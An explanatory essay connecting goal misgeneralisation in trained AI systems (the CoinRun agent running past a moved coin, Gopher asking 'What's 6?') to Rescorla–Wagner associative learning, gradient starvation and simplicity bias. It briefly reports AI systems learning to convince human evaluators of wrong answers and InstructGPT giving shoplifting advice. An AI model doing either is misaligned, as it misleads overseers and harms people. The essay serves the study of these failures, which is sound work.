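# Associative and causal learning, and why the difference matters for goal misgeneralisation

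## Goal misgeneralisation and the question of cue or cause

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a trained AI system competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations, although the reward in training was correct. It can arise when some other feature regularly accompanied the reward and the system came to pursue that feature. Psychologists have studied a similar ambiguity in animals and people for decades. A cue is any feature of a situation that a learner can use to predict an outcome. In associative learning, the learner picks up how strongly a cue predicts an outcome, without representing whether the cue causes it. In causal learning, the learner finds out which events cause which others, so it can predict the result of an action or of changed circumstances.

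### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how trained systems cope with levels they have never played. A character starts at the far left of a level and a single coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between. The level ends when the character dies, collects the coin or reaches 1,000 time steps. A program generates the levels, so memorising one route doesn't help on new ones.

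In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to play this game by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from a numerical score called the reward. The reward was 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. At each step the agent, which is the system that acts, received the pixels of the game screen and selected a move. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes, and training adjusts the policy to collect more reward. The agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. In every level the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the agent became good at getting there.

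The researchers then moved the coin. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it is later used in. The agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

The share of coins it collected is a poor measure by itself, because a character that keeps running right will bump into many coins on the way. To allow for this, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and compared their trained agent with a policy that only ever moved or jumped to the right. Over 50,000 levels with the coin moved, the trained agent collected it 59.13% of the time and the simpler policy 55.50%. They attributed the gap of 3.63 percentage points to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, ran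 a neater control by making the coin invisible, and the agent earned nearly the same reward as before. In the original experiment, the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained missed the coin less often than a policy blind to it would have, so the coin may still have influenced its behaviour somewhat.

The agent had two trained parts, an "actor" that selects moves and a "critic" that estimates how much reward is still to come, and they followed different things instead of the coin. The critic's estimates followed the end wall. They were highest at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The actor moved in a particular direction, even past the wall. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor carried on through it in all 114 cases where it got that far, leaving the spot that the critic rated best.

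The wall and the rightward direction are both spurious features, which means they predict the reward in the training data but not in general. "Go right" is a proxy goal, one that earns high reward in training because it coincides there with the intended goal.

### What counts as goal misgeneralisation

An agent can also fail in a new situation by losing its competence. Shah and colleagues show both failures in one agent, which another team had built to learn by watching others. It moved through a three-dimensional world and had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know in advance, with a positive reward for each correct sphere and a negative reward for each wrong one. In training it often had a partner that knew the order, and it did well by following. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it could no longer navigate competently and got stuck near the top of the map.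 When they instead swapped the partner for one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully avoided obstacles as it followed the new partner, but it received repeated negative rewards and scored far worse than random behaviour. Its observations included its past rewards throughout, so it had information that something had gone wrong.

The distinction matters in practice because an incompetent agent mostly achieves little, whereas a competent one can make a lot of progress towards the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that giving a planning agent a better model of how the world responds would normally help it generalise, but if the agent is wrong about what is worth achieving, the better model makes it more effective at achieving the wrong thing.

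The failure can also occur without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten worked examples of evaluating sums such as *j* + *o* − 6. Each example had exactly two unknowns, and the model's role was to ask for their values before answering. Gopher asked the right number of questions when a new sum had one or three unknowns. But when given 6 + 2, which has none, it asked "What's 6?", although the prompt included an instruction to give the answer once it knew all the values. In the examples, every correct answer had come after at least one question.

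A wrongly specified reward is a separate problem from goal misgeneralisation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were right, without making them right more often. The feedback itself favoured the bad behaviour. Langosco and colleagues offer a test that tells the two problems apart by scoring the unwanted behaviour with the training reward. The reward was wrong if the behaviour scores high, and the agent has misgeneralised if it scores low, as running past the coin does.

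The test needs a known reward, and with human feedback people often do not know what they rewarded. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting when asked. Shah and colleagues list this only as a possible example of goal misgeneralisation. Perhaps the model saw few harmful questions in training, and giving an informative answer had always worked. But the people rating its answers had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred the shoplifting advice, in which case the feedback was at fault. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that faulty feedback and goal misgeneralisation can also occur in the same system.

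The current concept of goal misgeneralisation comes from two papers, one by Langosco and colleagues and one by Shah and colleagues, both published in final form in 2022. Langosco and colleagues had released an earlier version in 2021 that used the term "objective robustness failure", and they credit work from 2019 with separating failures of goal from failures of capability. The two papers define the concept somewhat differently. Langosco and colleagues say a policy misgeneralises if it earns low reward in the new situation and its behaviour is more probable under a mixture of goal-seeking policies than under a mixture of policies with no goal. They tested this measure on paths they had constructed in a small grid, and it classed a path to the goal's old location as goal-directed and a randomly wandering path as not goal-directed. The calculation is intractable in anything as large as CoinRun.

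Shah and colleagues drop the restriction to reinforcement learning, but they also require that the model be capable of the intended goal in the new situation, meaning that a little further tuning would get it there. An agent that could not collect a moved coin even with such tuning would fall outside their definition. Neither definition requires an inner desire, because a "goal" is a task that the system's behaviour can be seen as solving.

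Later work has kept this core. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) restates it almost unchanged for language-model agents, and the *International AI Safety Report* loosens it to drawing "incorrect general lessons" from training data, which would also include much plain incompetence. The substantial revision is in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025), which no longer requires the proxy and the true goal to coincide everywhere in training. Suppose they require different behaviour in a fraction α of the training levels, and that the total reward in a level lies between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere then loses at most α on average. If training accepts any policy within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, it can accept this one, so rare counterexamples may not be enough to rule it out.

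"Low reward" still lacks a definition. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, call the 2022 definition "semi-formal" for that reason, and propose judging the results of agents in general against what would have happened if nobody had deployed them. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, keep the definition and ask more broadly whether one can predict from an agent's whole training history which goals, intended or not, it will pursue in unfamiliar settings.

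### The barometer and the storm

All these cases involve an old distinction, which a household barometer can illustrate. Suppose someone finds that a storm follows on 60% of days when the needle is low and on 10% of other days. The needle and the storm are associated, so knowing one helps to predict the other. The usual measure of association is contingency, written ΔP, which is the probability of the outcome when the cue is present minus its probability when the cue is absent. Here it is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.

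The needle does not cause storms. A cause produces its effect, so changing the cause changes the effect. A fall in air pressure moves the needle and is also one of the conditions that bring the storm. But the needle and the pressure fall together in every line of the diary, so a reader who knew no physics could not tell from it which of them matters. This problem is called confounding, and it arises when two candidate causes occur together so regularly that the data cannot separate them.

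Pushing the barometer's needle down by hand would show whether a low reading causes storms or only predicts them. This is an intervention, which sets a variable directly and so cuts its link to its usual causes. The needle is now low because someone pushed it, and this does not make storms more frequent. Someone who had learned only the association would still expect a storm and bring in the washing.

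In CoinRun, the coin and the end of the level are confounded in the same way. During training, the agent received a reward whenever it reached the coin and never otherwise. The same was true of reaching the right-hand end, so each has a ΔP of 1. The agent could act as well as observe, but none of its actions could separate the coin from the end of the level, which the researchers did only after training.

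### Which feature, and would a causal learner do better?

When two features always accompany reward, the reward does not determine which one the agent comes to pursue, because it is the same for both. Langosco and colleagues expect this to depend on which is easier to learn. A proxy may rest on simpler features than the intended goal, or the agent may succeed at it more often. A forum post, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, speculates that simple goals win because they constrain fewer of a network's parameters, so training can reach them in more ways. A reader replied that the order in which things are learned may matter more. The post reports no experiments, and the two suggestions can favour different goals, since a goal that is simple to encode need not be the one that training reaches first.

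A learner that represents causes might avoid the mistake. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, holds that standard agents exploit any feature correlated with reward, whether or not the correlation is causal. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) gives an example from the video game Pong. An agent can do well by watching the opponent's paddle, because its position correlates with the ball's, but it misses the ball once the opponent behaves differently or disappears from view. An agent whose model of the game led it to act on the ball's own movement would keep playing well.

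That argument is sound only if the learner already has the right causal model. It can't get that model from CoinRun's training levels, which are equally compatible with "the wall produces the reward" and "the coin produces the reward". A causal learner has no more data than any other, but it could represent the two possibilities separately and treat the question as unsettled until it has evidence that distinguishes them.

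A causal learner has a clearer advantage when the proxy really is a means to the reward. In another game that Langosco and colleagues tested, keys open chests, and only opening chests earns reward. An agent trained where keys were scarce kept collecting them where they were plentiful, even when it had far more than it could use. Keys help to produce reward only while there are chests left to open, and a learner that represented how they do so would have a reason to stop collecting them.

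Psychologists disagree about whether animals and people learn associatively or causally. In associative accounts, the best known of which is the model Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972, experience strengthens or weakens links between cues and outcomes, and a judgement that one thing causes another largely reflects the strength of the link between them. On the causal side, Patricia Cheng, Michael Waldmann and others hold that people start by assuming that some events have the power to produce others, then use the data to work out which events do so and how strongly. Both sides have to explain cue competition, the finding that what is learned about one cue depends on the other cues present with it. Its two standard forms are blocking and overshadowing. The two accounts suggest different outcomes for an agent in CoinRun. If the agent learns only links, the coin and the wall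 compete for strength, and the agent will follow whichever gained more when the two are separated. If it represents causes, the coin and the wall are rival explanations of the same reward, and the training levels give it no reason to settle on either.

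## How learning from prediction error builds associations

Rescorla and Wagner devised their 1972 model, a single learning rule, for Pavlovian conditioning, in which a neutral stimulus such as a tone signals an event that matters to the animal, such as food. After enough pairings, the animal salivates at the tone alone. Psychologists have since applied the rule much more widely. *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model* (Siegel and Allan, 1996) lists uses in research on human category learning and colour aftereffects.

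### The rule, one trial at a time

The rule gives each cue an associative strength, *V*, which is a number for how strongly the cue predicts the outcome. On every trial, the strength of each cue that is present changes by

ΔVᵢ = αᵢβ(λ − ΣV)

Here ΔVᵢ is the change in the strength of cue *i*, and λ is the maximum strength the outcome can support, which is higher for a larger outcome and zero if there is none. ΣV is the total strength of all the cues present, which is what the animal predicts. The bracket is therefore the prediction error, the difference between the actual outcome and the predicted one. αᵢ and β are learning rates between 0 and 1. αᵢ is the cue's salience, meaning how readily a learner notices it, regardless of how well it predicts the outcome, and β depends on the outcome.

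Suppose a tone comes before food, with α = 0.5, β = 0.4 and λ = 1. Each trial then corrects a fifth of the error.

| Trial | Strength before | Error | Change | Strength after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.128 | 0.488 |

Learning is fastest at the start, when the food is a complete surprise, and it slows as the tone comes to predict the food. If the tone then sounds without food, λ is 0, so the error is negative and the associative strength falls.

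### Why cues compete

Older theories also had a shrinking error, but in those of Clark Hull and of Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller, each cue had its own, λ − Vᵢ. *PALMS* (2026), which describes a program that simulates conditioning models, notes that the new idea was that all the cues present share one error. Gluck (2007) points out that theories with separate errors could not explain how training with one cue affects learning about another, because they assumed that the animal learns about each cue independently.

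If a tone and a light always come together before food and each has its own prediction error, the associative strength of both rises to λ. If they share an error, learning stops when their combined strength reaches λ, so the more one cue gains, the less the other can. The rule explains cue competition in this way. In overshadowing, two new cues divide λ between them. In blocking, an established cue already predicts the food, which leaves almost no error to strengthen a new cue.

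The shared error can also give a cue negative strength. Suppose the tone alone still brings food, but the tone and light together bring nothing. On the first combined trial, a fully trained tone predicts 1 and the outcome is 0, so the error is −1 and the light's strength falls below zero. With enough trials of both kinds, the tone settles at 1 and the light at −1, so they cancel when presented together. If the light had its own separate error, its strength would have stayed at zero, because it started there and was never paired with food. Animals behave as the shared error predicts. Pearce and Bouton (2001), in *Theories of Associative Learning in Animals*, report that such a light suppresses responding to other cues for the same outcome, and that animals are slow to learn about it if it is later paired with food.

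### The same rule in machine learning

In 1960 the engineers Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published a procedure, now often called the delta rule, for training a simple network. Sutton and Barto (1987), in *A Temporal-Difference Model of Classical Conditioning*, recall pointing out in 1981 that the Rescorla–Wagner model is nearly identical to this rule. They found the similarity unsurprising because animals and adaptive machines face similar demands.

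The delta rule follows from a short calculation. A linear predictor multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds the results, giving the prediction ŷ = Σwᵢxᵢ. If the right answer was *y*, the squared error is E = ½(y − ŷ)². Gradient descent changes each weight a little in the direction that reduces E. The slope of E with respect to wᵢ is −(y − ŷ)xᵢ, so the change is

Δwᵢ = η(y − ŷ)xᵢ

where η is the learning rate. Let xᵢ be 1 when a cue is present and 0 when it is absent, replace *y* with λ and η with αᵢβ, and the result is the Rescorla–Wagner rule. An animal that followed it would be fitting a regression line, one trial at a time.

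By 1995 researchers were using equivalence to the Rescorla–Wagner model as a benchmark for neural network models, according to *Assessment of the Rescorla-Wagner model*. Dawson (2008) found that a perceptron, a network with a single layer of trained weights, can make different predictions about conditioning experiments than the Rescorla–Wagner model despite their formal equivalence, and he attributes this to differences between the two algorithms. One possible source is a nonlinear output. If the network passes its weighted sum through a curve *f*, each update is multiplied by the curve's slope, f′, as the derivation in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) shows. Where the curve is nearly flat, the network learns little even from a large error.

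Gradient descent trains the weights in every layer of a deep network. With squared error, any weight θ changes by η(y − ŷ) times the slope of the prediction with respect to θ. All the updates therefore still depend on the same error, so learning slows throughout the network once the prediction is good, whichever features made it good. Classifiers and language models usually train on a different loss, but their error signal at the output is also the observed answer minus the predicted probability.

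The difference is that a deep network also changes its features. In a conditioning model the experimenter decides what the cues are, and their saliences stay fixed. In a deep network the early layers build the features that the last layer weighs, and both change during training. Even a tiny network shows why this matters. Give each input two weights in a row, so that ŷ = Σaᵢbᵢxᵢ. The strength of input *i* is now aᵢbᵢ, and for small steps it changes by

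η(y − ŷ)xᵢ(aᵢ² + bᵢ²)

The last bracket acts like a salience that grows with the input's weights. If an input gains an early lead, its weights grow faster and the lead widens. This does not happen under the Rescorla–Wagner rule.

Temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, extends the rule in another direction. Rescorla and Wagner treated a trial as a single event, so their rule makes no prediction about the interval between tone and food, although this interval strongly affects conditioning. Sutton and Barto's model updates its predictions from moment to moment, using the error

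δ = r + γP(next) − P(now)

where *r* is the reward, *P* is the predicted future reward and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. A rise in the prediction can now do the work of a reward. In one of Ivan Pavlov's experiments, a dog that had learned to expect food after the sound of a metronome then saw a black square before the metronome, with no food. Within ten trials it salivated at the square. The Rescorla–Wagner rule can't explain this, because λ was zero on those trials. In the temporal-difference model the metronome raises *P*, which produces a positive error, and the square gains strength from it. Cues still compete, because *P* is still a sum over the cues present.

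The critic in the CoinRun agent likewise predicts future reward, though with a deep network. The actor is less like an animal in a conditioning experiment, because it chooses moves and its weights do not add up to a prediction of reward. It is trained with a policy gradient, which makes an action more probable if it turned out better than the critic predicted and less probable if it turned out worse, with the prediction error scaling the update. Features still compete, but more weakly. With the usual way of turning a network's outputs into action probabilities, the average update shrinks as the policy becomes nearly certain of a move, whichever features made it certain. An actor that already runs right almost every time therefore has little to learn from the coin. The actor's choices also affect which situations it encounters next, whereas in Pavlovian conditioning the experimenter controls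 every trial.

### What the strengths settle at

The barometer example shows what associations the rule produces. Storms occur on 60% of days when the needle is low and on 10% of other days. The low needle is one cue, and everything that is always present is treated as a second, constant background cue. The value of λ is 1 on days with a storm and 0 on days without, and β is the same for both kinds of day.

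On days when the needle is not low, only the background is present. Its strength V₀ stops changing on average when it equals the probability of a storm on those days, so V₀ = 0.1. On days when the needle is low, both cues are present and the average error is zero when V₀ + V₁ = 0.6. The needle's strength V₁ is therefore 0.5, which equals ΔP. With small learning rates, the strengths stay close to these values, varying slightly with each day's weather.

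According to the textbook chapter *Representation-Level & Behavioral-Level Theories of Classical Conditioning*, Rescorla first proposed that animals learn contingencies, but abandoned this approach for the 1972 theory. A learner following that theory's rule picks up the contingency without counting days or calculating a probability.

The Rescorla–Wagner rule also describes fairly well how people's judgements change before they settle. *Dynamical Causal Learning*, by Danks, Griffiths and Tenenbaum, compares several models with an experiment in which people judged whether camouflage made a tank more or less likely to be destroyed, giving a new rating after every five cases. When 75% of camouflaged tanks and 25% of the others were destroyed, ratings rose gradually. When 75% of both were destroyed, ratings began above zero and then fell to zero. The Rescorla–Wagner rule produces both patterns,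 while recalculating ΔP from all the cases so far produces neither. When the rates are equal, the camouflage and the background both gain strength early on because destruction is frequent. The uncamouflaged tanks then raise the background's strength until it accounts for all the destruction, and the camouflage loses the strength it had gained.

With several candidate causes, the relevant quantity is the conditional ΔP, which compares cases with and without one cue while the others stay the same. Danks and colleagues report that the rule settles at this value whenever it exists and is the same whichever other cues are present. In CoinRun's training levels, the coin has no conditional ΔP because no level has a wall without a coin for comparison. The rule still settles, because any strengths for the coin and the wall that add up to λ leave no error. The starting strengths and the saliences determine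 how λ is divided between them.

The rule does not distinguish a needle that fell by itself from one that someone pushed down, because the two strengths add up to 0.6 either way. It also does not distinguish causes from effects, so the calculation is the same whether it is used to predict smoke from fire or fire from smoke.

Even for real causes, the learned strengths can be inaccurate measures of how often each cause produces the effect. If two causes can each produce an effect independently, they will sometimes both do so on the same occasion, so the probability of the effect when both are present is less than the sum of their separate probabilities. Yuille (2005), in *The Rescorla-Wagner Algorithm and Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Causal Parameters*, proved that the standard rule does not converge to the true probabilities in that case, though it does when the effects are additive.

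### Rival associative theories

Nicholas Mackintosh proposed in 1975 that salience changes with experience. An animal pays more attention to a cue that predicts the outcome better than the other cues present, and less to one that predicts it no better. In his theory, each cue has its own error, λ − Vᵢ, and blocking occurs because the animal stops attending to the redundant cue. Pearce and Bouton consider the evidence on attention contradictory. In some of the supporting experiments, animals learned to use the colour of a pattern to find reward and to ignore the direction of its lines. When given new colours and new lines, they learned more readily if colour still predicted reward. Some experiments on blocking support Mackintosh's theory and others support a shared error, so both processes probably contribute. The small network with two weights per input combines features of both, since its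 inputs share an error but learn at rates that grow with success.

Pearce and Hall (1980) proposed nearly the opposite, that animals learn most readily about cues whose consequences are still uncertain. In their model, how readily a cue enters new associations depends on how surprising the outcome was the last time the cue appeared. Once a tone reliably predicts food, the animal has little reason to keep processing it. The two theories therefore make different predictions about a cue that has always been followed by reward. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (2026) points out that such a cue should support faster learning of a new discrimination than a cue with uncertain consequences if Mackintosh is right, and slower learning if Pearce and Hall are. Some later models combine both mechanisms.

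Ralph Miller's comparator hypothesis holds that cues compete when the animal responds, rather than when it learns. The animal learns a link between each cue and the outcome by simple pairing. Its response to a cue depends on how that cue's link compares with the links for the surroundings and for other cues present in training. This helps explain a result that the Rescorla–Wagner rule is known to get wrong. Danks and colleagues note that if people see A and C together followed by an effect, and later see A alone followed by the same effect, they rate C as not causal. The rule leaves C moderately strong because it cannot change the strength of an absent cue. If people compare links, the later trials strengthen A and so make C look weaker. A revised form of the Rescorla–Wagner rule can also explain the result, by letting the strengths of absent cues change. Mathematical versions of the comparator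 hypothesis make some other predictions that are hard to reconcile with the data.

### Does dopamine carry the prediction error?

Many neuroscientists think the brain computes something like the temporal-difference error. An unexpected reward produces a burst of activity in dopamine neurons in the midbrain, and once a cue reliably predicts the reward, the burst comes at the cue instead. The model that treats these bursts as prediction errors fits many experiments. Dayan and Long point out that, like the Rescorla–Wagner model, it assumes that predictions from several cues add up. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* (Nasser, Calu and colleagues, 2017) reviews evidence that prediction errors also support learning well beyond assigning a value to a cue.

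Huijeong Jeong and colleagues challenged the prediction-error account in 2022 with a retrospective model called ANCCR, short for "adjusted net contingency for causal relations". In ANCCR, the animal works backwards from a reward to learn which cues preceded it more often than chance would explain, whereas in a prospective model it learns how likely a reward is after a cue. Dopamine in ANCCR signals that a cue and a reward are causally associated, rather than signalling a prediction error.

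The strongest recent evidence for the retrospective side concerns timing. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) found that mice learned at a rate proportional to the time between rewards. So if rewards come ten times further apart, mice should learn about ten times as much from each pairing, and the total learned in an hour should stay the same. The original Rescorla–Wagner rule gives a strength of 0.488 after the three trials in the table whether they are a minute or an hour apart. The finding is therefore strong evidence against a fixed learning rate per trial, but weaker evidence against prediction error itself, since a rule whose learning rate rose with the interval could fit the same pattern. ANCCR, however, offers a reason for the pattern, because its memory of earlier events fades more slowly when rewards are further apart.

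Qian and colleagues tested the two accounts by adding extra rewards to a task in which a cue already predicted reward. Extra rewards that arrived without warning weakened the original association more than extra rewards that had their own cue. A prospective account predicts this difference, because only the unannounced rewards make reward more likely when no cue is present. A retrospective account predicts no difference, because both kinds equally reduce the share of rewards that followed the original cue. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) argues that it is premature to favour the prospective account on this evidence. Animals may come to treat two cues for the same reward as alike, which would partly protect the original association as long as some cue came before every reward. This would make the result compatible with ANCCR, but only with an added assumption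 about how the animals generalise, so the experiment does not settle the dispute.

Even if ANCCR is right about dopamine, "causal" has a weaker meaning in that model than in causal learning. The model uses the order and timing of events the animal has observed. A low barometer needle precedes storms much more often than chance would predict, so an animal that knew only the needle and the storms could learn a "causal" association between them, even though the needle doesn't cause storms.

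## Overshadowing and the features that networks learn first

Overshadowing occurs when training a cue together with another, usually more noticeable, cue weakens learning about the first. Pavlov reported it in 1927. In a typical experiment, one group of animals receives a light and a tone together before food, and another group receives only the light before food. When both groups are later tested with the light alone, the first group responds less, although both saw the light before food equally often. *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability* gives the example of a squirrel that finds fruit under a tree with a distinctive shape and, in one season, a distinctive smell. The squirrel learns to track the fruit by smell, and when the smell is gone it fails to recognise the tree as a source of food.

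### How two perfect predictors share the credit

The Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts overshadowing, and CoinRun's coin and end wall can serve as the two cues. Suppose they always appear together with a reward of 1, and both start with no associative strength. The wall is easier to notice, so its learning rate is 0.4 and the coin's is 0.1.

| Trial | Shared error | Coin after | Wall after | Coin if trained alone |
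|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.175 | 0.7 | 0.271 |
| Eventually | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |

The wall gains four times as much associative strength as the coin on every trial, so their strengths settle at 0.8 and 0.2. Both predict the reward perfectly, and the split is unequal only because their learning rates differ. If the coin later appears away from the wall, the learner expects a reward of 0.2 at the coin and 0.8 at the wall.

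According to the table, overshadowing should be absent after one trial and grow with training, but experiments with rats have found that long training weakens it. In these experiments, a thirsty rat learns that a cue signals a shock, and learning is measured by how much the cue suppresses drinking. *Cue Competition and Incidental Learning* (Schmidt and De Houwer, 2019) lists other conditions that weaken overshadowing, including longer cues and closely spaced trials. *Counteraction between overshadowing and degraded contingency treatments* (Urcelay and Miller, 2006) found that a weak contingency also weakens it. The Rescorla–Wagner rule has particular trouble explaining the effect of long training, because once the shared error reaches zero, further trials cannot increase the coin's associative strength.

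Timing can matter for people too. In *Further evidence for the role of temporal contiguity as a determinant of overshadowing*, Alcalá, Ogallar and colleagues (2023) taught people to avoid an unpleasant outcome that followed certain sounds. Overshadowing occurred when the outcome came as soon as the sounds ended. With a five-second gap, people avoided the outcome about as much whether they had learned the sound alone or in a pair. In *Contiguity and overshadowing interactions in the rapid-streaming procedure*, people rated cues, and a gap showed only a weak tendency to reduce overshadowing, though the amount of overshadowing depended on the contingency.

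### Gradient starvation

Something similar happens when gradient descent trains a classifier. Suppose a model gives each example a score *s* = Σwᵢxᵢ, and the right label *y* is +1 or −1. The usual loss is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−ys)), which is the two-class form of cross-entropy. Taking its slope gives the change in each weight,

Δwᵢ = ηᵢyxᵢ / (1 + e^(ys))

where ηᵢ is the learning rate. The fraction 1/(1 + e^(ys)) is the probability that the model still gives to the wrong label. It is 0.5 when the score is 0, 0.12 when the score for the right label is 2, and 0.007 when it is 5. The same fraction multiplies the update of every weight, so once an easy feature has raised the score, the gradient that would teach the harder feature shrinks.

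If the coin and the wall keep their learning rates of 0.1 and 0.4, the model reaches a score of 5 after about 300 updates, with the coin contributing 1 and the wall 4. The model would then be 98% confident of a reward if it saw only the wall, but 73% confident if it saw only the coin. Under logistic loss the weights keep growing, so more training would increase the coin's weight. But reaching 98% confidence from the coin alone would take about a billion updates, because the combined score would have to rise to 20, where the gradient is tiny. With hinge loss, another common loss, updates stop once the score passes a fixed threshold.

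Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect gradient starvation. They studied a small network in which every example of a class contains one feature and only some contain a second. Neither feature appears in the other class, so either one is enough to identify the class. Suppose the second feature appears in 10% of the examples, and training stops when the network is 99.99% confident about examples with only the common feature. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the network is then at most 72% confident about an example with only the rare one.

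They also trained a deep network on photographs of cats and dogs after brightening all the dogs and darkening all the cats. It classified new photographs altered in the same way with 100% accuracy, but scored 43.2% on unaltered ones, which is worse than guessing. They attribute this to brightness occurring more often than features such as whiskers. But brightness is also simpler to compute, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

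Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) defined the effect generally in *Gradient Starvation*. One feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens in very wide networks that behave almost linearly during training, when two features differ in strength and their learning is linked. In a small demonstration, they trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two curved bands of points. When the bands overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network used both axes and learned a curved boundary. When they moved the bands just far enough apart for a straight line to separate them, the network used only the horizontal axis. Neither longer training nor several standard techniques for improving generalisation restored the curved boundary.

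The paper illustrates the problem with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can get every training example right by following the arrows. Once it does, there is no error left to train it to learn chess from the positions, even though the book contains the information needed to play well.

One of their larger experiments is weaker evidence than it first appears. Networks had to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and each image had a colour that matched the label 80% or 90% of the time. An ordinarily trained network scored only 23.7% when the researchers reversed the link between colour and label. But a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a digit's shape could predict at most 75% of them. Colour was the better predictor in training, and any learner that chose features by accuracy would have relied on it. More informatively, a penalty on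 large outputs raised the score to 68.4% with the same training data, although the researchers tuned the penalty using the reversed images. The network with the penalty still learned the colour, but its predictions from colour were less confident, and it learned the shapes as well.

### Simple features and available features

The coin kept a fifth of the credit in the worked example, but deep networks can ignore the harder feature almost completely. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, using features of known complexity. They measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight cuts are needed to separate the classes using that feature alone. A simple feature needs one cut, while a harder one, in which the two classes alternate in five bands, needs four.

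Their main artificial dataset had one simple feature and 49 five-band features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. After training, they shuffled features among the test examples to see which ones the network used. Shuffling the simple feature reduced performance to chance, while shuffling the other 49 together had no effect. A network trained without the simple feature reached 100% accuracy using the harder ones, so they were not too hard to learn.

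The same thing happened with images that showed a handwritten digit above a photograph, always a zero above a car or a one above a truck. Four standard image networks relied only on the digit, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

The small network with two weights per input suggests why the split can be so extreme, since an early lead widens as it trains. If the coin and the wall each start with a strength of 0.01 and keep their learning rates of 0.1 and 0.4, then by the time the error disappears the wall's strength has grown about 97-fold, to roughly 0.97, and the coin's only about threefold, to roughly 0.03. The Rescorla–Wagner rule gives 0.8 for the wall and 0.2 for the coin.

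Networks can rely on a simple feature even when harder ones are more accurate. In another experiment, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues made the simple feature noisy, so that it predicted only 95% of labels, while each of the harder features still predicted all of them. The networks used only the noisy feature and scored about 95% on new examples. They scored between 98% and nearly 100% on the training examples, presumably because they had memorised many of the exceptions, which left little error from which to learn the harder features.

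These experiments used artificial or partly artificial data because, as Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, "feature" has no general definition, and it is easier to say what the features are in an image made by joining two others. The experiments therefore do not establish how extreme the bias is in ordinary photographs.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. Availability corresponds to salience in conditioning. The paper defines a shortcut as a feature that is more available but less predictive than the one the network should use, and shortcut learning as reliance on such features.

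In one study, researchers generated data with two correlated features and made one more available by scaling it up in the input. Because of the correlation, even an ideal classifier would make some use of the less predictive feature. The researchers therefore measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut, the feature that was more available but less predictive, than an ideal classifier would. When both features were right 90% of the time, networks favoured the more available one. Networks also relied too much on a shortcut that was right 85% of the time if it was 64 times as large in the input, and deeper networks relied on it even more.

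Networks without nonlinear units showed little of this bias. The Rescorla–Wagner rule is also linear, but it favours the more salient cue when, as with the coin and the wall, the cues always occur together and any division of the credit fits the data. Hermann and colleagues' features sometimes disagreed, so the data determined how much weight a linear model should give each one, and availability affected only how fast the model learned. In nonlinear networks, the bias remained even though the data could distinguish the features. Hermann and colleagues also derived this contrast mathematically, using several approximations, for very wide networks with one hidden layer.

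An object's size in an image can also make it more available. When the colours of a circle and a square both predicted the label, a standard image network favoured the larger shape, even if its colour was the less reliable guide. Networks trained on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water, showed a related effect. They relied on the background more than its predictivity justified, and shrinking it or removing its colour made them better at classifying birds on the "wrong" background. This makes it plausible that CoinRun's end wall was more available than its small coin, though nobody has measured this in the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained.

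Availability and predictivity are harder to separate when researchers measure availability in a dataset instead of setting it. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that the measured availability of a shortcut rose as its correlation with the true label increased. The measure can also miss a shortcut if the network learns another one first.

### Colour or shape?

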